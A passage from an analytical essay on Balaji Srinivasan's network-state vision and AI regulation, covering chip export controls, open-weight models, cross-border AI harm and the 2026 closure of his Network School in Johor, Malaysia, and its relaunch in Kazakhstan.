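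By 2025 Srinivasan was relying more on the observation that AI still needed prompting. Buterin disagreed in *Vitalik on the return of Ethereum*, an episode of The Network State Podcast posted that July. He cited a chart in which the length of task that AI could complete alone doubled about every seven months, and said it would reach a human lifetime by around 2035. That date is about right for a working lifetime of 80,000 hours, which would take a little over sixteen doublings, or between nine and ten years, starting from one hour in early 2025. Srinivasan doubted that the trend would continue without new breakthroughs, because training data was running out and models lost coherence on long tasks.

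In his essay, published after July 2025, he calls today's AI "middle-to-middle" because a person writes the prompt and checks the result, and AI does the part in between. He allows that this could change, and by December 2026 the developers were planning for it, which makes Labenz's worry more pressing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asking for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its successors (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), and Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version to itself.

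Another of his reasons, reflected in the essay's title, is that he expects a balance of power among many strong AIs, each allied with its own humans, because no developer has a huge lead. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this world, one with a handful of competing AIs and one with an almost unlimited number. The evidence Srinivasan gives, several leading models with similar abilities, fits the first better. Competition among them might stop any one AI from ruling the world, but somebody could still use one to attack a hospital.

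### Harm that crosses borders

When Bryan Johnson flew to Próspera for gene therapy, most of the risk was his own, and he could read the waiver before deciding whether to sign it. If someone in a lightly regulated country uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers on another continent, the patients there haven't consented to the risk. Much of Srinivasan's case against the FDA is that adults may take risks with their own bodies, but that argument doesn't justify putting other people at risk.

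Labenz put the problem to Srinivasan in terms of pathogens. He said that even if a government laboratory did cause the pandemic, it would be strange to respond by sending every home in the world a kit for engineering viruses and hoping that people found something useful. Srinivasan conceded that one bad option doesn't make its opposite good, but he thought that asking the American and Chinese governments to prevent pandemics was worse than almost anything else, given their record. He added that a rule needs "guys with guns" to enforce it, and that Washington can no longer enforce its rules on the rest of the world.

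He may be right that no global rule is coming, but that doesn't make the harm acceptable to those who suffer it. His own forecast suggests the harm could be large. In the June 2026 talk he expected someone to release an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, after which anything in the cloud that can be hacked by AI "probably will be". He said attackers have the advantage because they need to succeed only once. He advised people to keep their files and AI models on their own machines and to put public services on well-tested blockchains. A hospital or a water company would need years to follow that advice, though a programmer could do it in a weekend.

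In 2023 Srinivasan gave a more general answer, that if everyone has a powerful AI, nobody has an advantage. That would work if defending were about as easy as attacking, but his 2026 talk gives reasons to think it isn't. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) makes a better case for spreading AI widely. Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, regards concentrated power as the greatest risk and argues that defenders of critical infrastructure need broad access to AI. Under the June restrictions, for example, a utility outside the hundred or so vetted partners couldn't use Mythos to look for security holes in its own systems. Naam's argument supports getting strong models to defenders early, but it doesn't require giving those models to attackers on the same day.

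Cross-border harm also makes it harder to find a host state, because a government that shelters the developer of a model that criminals use against its neighbours can expect sanctions. Other countries would mostly leave it alone if it only permitted an untested medicine.

### Chips

A startup society that wanted to train its own frontier model would need the tens of thousands of chips calculated above, and today's best models use more. At roughly $25,000 each, 29,000 H100s would have cost over $700 million, not including the building and electricity.

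Moving a data centre out of the United States doesn't free it from US export controls, so having the money to build one might not be enough. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. It also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, including those from the Taiwanese factories that make most advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales to most countries, including India and Israel. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, but a future government could bring it back.

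In 2023 Srinivasan said that Washington couldn't stop China from developing AI by denying it chips, and so far he has been right. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) puts open-source and Chinese models only a few months behind the leading American ones. But China has its own chip makers and over a billion people, while a community with a few apartment blocks would have to buy its chips from somebody else.

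The best reply is that a network state doesn't need to train its own models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can download them, and smaller models can run on a laptop with no internet connection. Srinivasan described this in June 2026 and expected phones to run very good models too. Export controls on large chip shipments do little to stop people from running these models on computers they already own.

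Someone still has to train the next model, though. Srinivasan said in the same talk that open-weight developers were "distilling" the closed models (training on their outputs) and that the closed companies would struggle to earn back what they had spent. If he is right about both, the free models are reducing the income that pays for the closed models they depend on.

Open-weight models also reduce the need for a new country. A person in Lisbon who downloads a Chinese model gets much of what Srinivasan promises without waiting for governments to recognise a new state, although Portuguese and EU law still govern what they do with it. Sovereignty would matter more to a company that wanted to train a frontier model or sell access to one. That company would need a host country with chips, electricity and a government willing to resist American pressure.

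## The Network School in Malaysia and its closure

In September 2024 Srinivasan opened the Network School in a hotel in Forest City, a half-built development on man-made land in the Malaysian state of Johor, across the water from Singapore. Its announced goal, quoted in The Point, was "bootstrapping a startup society capable of bootstrapping other startup societies". The campus was the Marina Hotel, according to NewPages' *Broken $100 Billion Dream City Becomes Refuge for Tech Utopians*, although Tabla reported that Srinivasan had acquired an island for the school.

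The school began as a 90-day pilot, and sources disagree about how many people took part. Ang (2026), in *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron*, gives a figure of around 100. CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026) gives 128, which was Srinivasan's own count, and the *Balaji Srinivasan* page on Kris Yotam's wiki gives 150. TheVALUE of 128 is probably closest, since it looks like a headcount and the others are round numbers.

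Early in 2025 Srinivasan extended the programme to a year. *Blockchain Nation-Building Test in Malaysia* (Mori, 2025) reported that nearly 400 people were paying $1,500 a month by that August. That comes to about $7 million a year. *The Network State* expects governments to take a society seriously only if it has at least 100,000 people, so the school had reached about 0.4% of the target.

The fee covered a room, meals, a gym and a workspace. Residents exercised together, took classes on AI, blockchains and starting a company, and joined workshops and hackathons, where programmers build something in a day or two. Buterin and Johnson came to speak. Coinbase, Anthropic's Claude and the blockchain projects Ethereum and Solana held events on campus. Some participants told the *Straits Times* that similar programmes in Silicon Valley or the United Arab Emirates cost three to five times as much.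 A programmer could legally have done all of this in San Francisco, so the price and the people there were more of an attraction than the law.

### Forest City and its tax breaks

Country Garden, a Chinese property developer, launched Forest City in 2016 as a home for 700,000 people. Most Malaysians couldn't afford the apartments, so the company aimed them at buyers in China. China's limits on taking money abroad, the pandemic and the collapse of the Chinese property market cut off those buyers. Builders finished about 15% of the project, and Ang puts occupancy at 1%.

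An empty hotel less than an hour from Singapore suited Srinivasan, who had moved to Singapore from the United States. In *Why did Stu Woo of the Wall Street Journal Follow Me*, he attributes the move partly to violence and political extremism in the United States and partly to his admiration for Singapore. He had emigrated in the ordinary way, to a country with strict laws and a powerful government. Johor also had reasons to welcome the school. Lee Ting Han, the state's investment official, said it had brought "an energy to the area that was missing".

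Malaysia has also made Forest City a special financial zone. In September 2024 the government offered a zero tax rate to family offices (private firms that manage a rich family's money) and a 15% income tax rate to skilled workers. These tax breaks don't change what people may build, so a company that moved to Forest City to test an unapproved drug or AI system would have paid less tax but faced the same regulators as everyone else in Malaysia.

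### What the school had permission to do

NSO Malaysia, the company that ran the school, needed the same permits as any other business. One of its two premises was licensed as an office and the other had no business licence, according to Bernama's *MBIP Issues Stop-business Notice To Network School In Forest City* (2026). The company also had a licence for its signboard and Malaysia Digital status, a federal designation that can bring tax incentives and make it easier to hire foreigners. The status did not exempt the company from regulation. Bernama's *MDEC Takes Immediate Action To Revoke Malaysia Digital Status of Network School* (2026) explains that a company with the status must hold every licence its activities need and comply with all applicable regulations.

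None of these permissions exempted the school from any Malaysian law on technology, so someone building an AI product in Forest City was subject to the same technology laws as a programmer in Kuala Lumpur. In the month the school opened, Malaysia had no AI statute, only new voluntary guidelines.

Most residents didn't have a long-term right to be in the country either. When immigration officers checked 266 foreigners at the campus in July 2026, 256 held social visit passes, the kind tourists use, and the other ten had passes from Malaysia's scheme for digital nomads, people who work remotely while travelling (The Next Web, *Network School founder says Malaysia immigration probe risks its tech ambitions*). A society whose members are nearly all on tourist passes will have trouble keeping them for a year, and Srinivasan had been trying to fix this.

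### April to July 2026

On 17 April 2026 Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, visited the campus. He posted that what he saw had "reaffirmed Malaysia's position as a rising destination for global tech talent". Some people online asked why a minister was supporting a project tied to Srinivasan's ideas about new forms of government, and the post later disappeared.

Malay Mail's *‘Network School’ project in Johor by ex-Coinbase tech chief draws govt interest* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in May that Srinivasan had met officials privately in April. He showed them a redesigned version of Malaysia's visa application system and suggested fast-track visas for his participants. The Exchange Asia's *American Tech Investor Srinivasan Proposes Startup School In Malaysia* adds that the visas would have allowed longer stays than tourist passes. An adviser who attended called the talks "constructive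 and exploratory". This immigration proposal was the closest the school came to a special legal arrangement in Malaysia.

The trouble started on 10 July, when the school advertised itself as being on a "man-made island near Singapore". People online worked out that the island was in Johor. The same day, a pro-Palestinian group accused the school of bringing in Israelis, and a claim spread that they had entered on passports from other countries. Malaysia doesn't recognise Israel, and Israeli citizens need special permission to enter. In 2023, Srinivasan had also called his strategy of acquiring land and seeking self-determination "tech Zionism", a phrase that was poorly received in Malaysia, where most people side with the Palestinians.

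Officers inspected the campus on 14 July and found that all 266 foreigners, from 40 countries, had valid documents. They found no evidence for the story about passports. The next day Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would deport any Israelis involved in the school, according to The Nerd Reich's *Balaji Srinivasan’s Tech Cult Threatens Malaysia*. Malaysia's foreign minister later said that one person with both American and Israeli citizenship had been ordered to leave, and the US State Department summoned the Malaysian ambassador. So the accusers may have been right that an Israeli citizen was there.

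Srinivasan responded on 15 July by suspending a planned investment until Malaysia assured residents that it wouldn't treat them as illegal immigrants. The Next Web gives the sum as both 500 million US dollars and 500 million ringgit (about $122 million). On 16 July he asked, unsuccessfully, to meet the prime minister's office to negotiate a memorandum of understanding if Malaysia still wanted to become one of the world's top 20 technology hubs. If it didn't, he said, he would help move the capital of "billion dollar funds and trillion dollar companies" to other countries.

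On 17 July Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, announced that the city council had ordered the unlicensed premises to stop operating. The state's regent promised firm action if investigators found breaches and noted that foreigners' entry was a federal matter, Bernama's *Network School* reported. On 21 July the council revoked the school's licences at a special meeting, and the closure took effect the next day. Officers sealed one of the buildings while people with luggage said goodbye in a nearby hotel lobby, according to The Star's *Network School closed in Johor* (2026).

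### Was the licence a pretext?

The Star's *Johor authorities revoke Network School's business licences* (2026) lists the council's reasons. One unit had no business licence. The other had an office licence that didn't cover the company's activities there, which Onn Hafiz had described as classroom teaching and business promotion. The signboard also didn't match the one the council had approved. A language school or gym in Johor would have to follow the same rules. Mohd Jafni Md Shukor, a Johor official, said that any company that registers for one kind of business and runs another can expect to lose its licence. The operator hadn't appealed by 27 July, according to The Star's *No appeal by Network School operator so far, says Johor exco man* (2026).

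Srinivasan complained about how Malaysia had treated the residents, and he had a good case, because they had followed the immigration rules. The timing also counts in the school's favour. It had operated for almost two years, and a federal minister had toured it in April, before the council acted on its use of an office as a classroom. The council's first listed inspection was on 12 July, two days after the accusation about Israelis. A council might well have given a less controversial business time to apply for the right licence.

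Most likely, the allegations prompted the inspections and the inspections found real breaches. The school had made itself vulnerable by trying to negotiate special visas with the federal government while one of its premises lacked an ordinary licence from the city.

### The agreement with Kazakhstan

On 22 July, the day the closure took effect, Srinivasan announced a five-year memorandum of understanding with Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. Astana TV's *Қазақстанда Network School алғашқы кампусын ашу жоспарлануда* (2026) describes plans for a campus, AI courses, joint research, start-up support, and fellowships for people from abroad. The two sides would also explore holding a Network State conference in Kazakhstan in 2026 and look for better ways to attract foreign specialists.

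Srinivasan's announcement went further, promising "expedited visas, streamlined redomiciliation [moving a company's legal home], and active recruitment of talent". Astana TV's account of the memorandum mentions no exemption from any law. Such memorandums usually record what both sides intend, and a minister can't cancel an act of parliament by signing one. Kazakhstan also has more AI law than Malaysia had when the school opened there. Its AI statute, in force since January 2026, bans some uses and requires labels on AI-generated content.

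Companies in Kazakhstan can already get some separation from the country's legal system through the Astana International Financial Centre, which has its own courts and commercial rules based on English law. The centre took part in the school's launch, but companies unconnected with the school can register there too. Its rules cover matters such as contracts and finance, and Kazakhstan's criminal law still applies.

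On 27 July Srinivasan met Kazakhstan's prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, and presented a plan for a "Network City" of modular buildings in Burabay, a lakeside resort area north of the capital. According to the government's account, *Olzhas Bektenov Discusses with Founder of Network School Prospects* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan), private money would pay for it and Bektenov told state bodies to help. The project would later expand to Alatau City, a new city planned near Almaty.

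In early September the school officially launched at Alem.ai, an AI centre in Astana. Astana Hub, a state-backed technology cluster, announced that it would offer workspaces, courses, sports facilities and a programme for families. Kemelova (2026) reported in *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch* that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev welcomed the launch when he met Srinivasan on 4 November. Tokayev also gave Srinivasan a state medal, the Order of Dostyk ("friendship"), second class, according to Брынюк (2026) in *Президент наградил орденом основателя Network School Баладжи Шринивасана*. At the start of December, neither the school nor the Kazakh government had announced a finished campus, and Network City was still a plan.

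Kazakhstan wants the school because it is trying to become the region's centre for AI. *Kazakhstan Advances Regional AI Ambitions Through New Technology Hub* (Kemelova, 2026) describes the project as an addition to state-backed training schools and start-up programmes. The country is also preparing a "Data Center Valley" in the industrial city of Ekibastuz. *Kazakhstan Prepares Infrastructure for Global AI Companies and Hyperscalers* (The Astana Times) reports that the country hopes to attract foreign AI and cloud companies there. Workers have been surveying the ground and digging pits for the first blocks, according to *Olzhas Bektenov Reviews Progress in Preparation for the Data Center Valley Project* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan).

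Ang reports plans for a one-gigawatt data centre campus in Kazakhstan with partners such as Nvidia. A gigawatt could power several hundred thousand AI chips, far more than a training run at Biden's compute threshold would have needed. So Kazakhstan might one day have the computing power a frontier developer needs, which a hotel in Johor could not provide. But the chips would be American, and a government waiting for Nvidia to deliver them has a strong reason not to shelter a developer that the US government wants to restrict.

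### Farcaster

In October 2026 Srinivasan took over Farcaster, a social network popular with cryptocurrency developers, and users were banned afterwards. *Qué pinta Farcaster en el proyecto de Balaji en Kazajistán* (Fernandez, 2026) connects Farcaster to his plan for communities in Kazakhstan that combine housing, training, jobs and blockchain technology.

The bans show the founder's power that worried Buterin, because a new owner could change who was welcome in a community that hadn't chosen him. They don't by themselves show that Srinivasan governs harshly, since every large social network bans people. Farcaster's users can leave easily because their accounts are recorded on a blockchain and work with other apps, but leaving would be much harder if the community also provided their homes and jobs.

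### How much a startup society depends on its host

Critics such as CTech took the closure as proof that a would-be state depends on a real one. The Nerd Reich's *Malaysia Crushes Network School. Balaji Flees to Kazakhstan* recommends the closure as a model for other countries. The critics are right about the dependence. The school shut because it lost ordinary business permits, and the council didn't have to pass a new law or argue about sovereignty.

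The closure also weakens Srinivasan's old claim that governments listen more to people who can leave. He threatened to leave and take investors with him, and Malaysia let him. At their 2025 level, the school's fees came to about $7 million a year, while data centre companies were investing billions in the same state. The prime minister would also have had to explain any concession to angry voters. A much larger community might have had more influence. The digital minister's goodwill didn't help much, because the city controlled the licence.

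The school was a residential programme with a few hundred guests, and Malaysia had never recognised it as anything else, so critics go too far if they treat its closure as the defeat of a network state. The council also did not close it for trying out a forbidden technology. The closure is therefore little evidence of whether a government would tolerate unapproved medicine or AI. Próspera is a more direct test of that.

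Srinivasan's defenders can point out that he found a new host within a day and that the organisation launched again in about six weeks, with its founder, money and contacts intact. The closure also hurt Malaysia. Caixin's *Malaysia Shuts Down American Investor's Tech Enclave Over Israel Rumors* (2026) calls it a blow to Forest City, which was trying to reinvent itself.

Within a day, though, he found a ministry willing to sign a memorandum. The residents still had to leave, and The Star expected most of them to return to their own countries. The branches Srinivasan had planned in Miami, Dubai and Tokyo might have taken them in, but they were not open. His plan is for a society spread over several countries, which would be harder to shut down than the school was but would need licences and visas from each country.

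Tokayev's support probably protects the school better than a visit from Malaysia's digital minister did, because power in Kazakhstan is far more concentrated in the president. That concentration also leaves the school exposed if he changes his mind. The plan for Burabay includes the local administration, so this time Srinivasan is at least talking to local officials before he builds.
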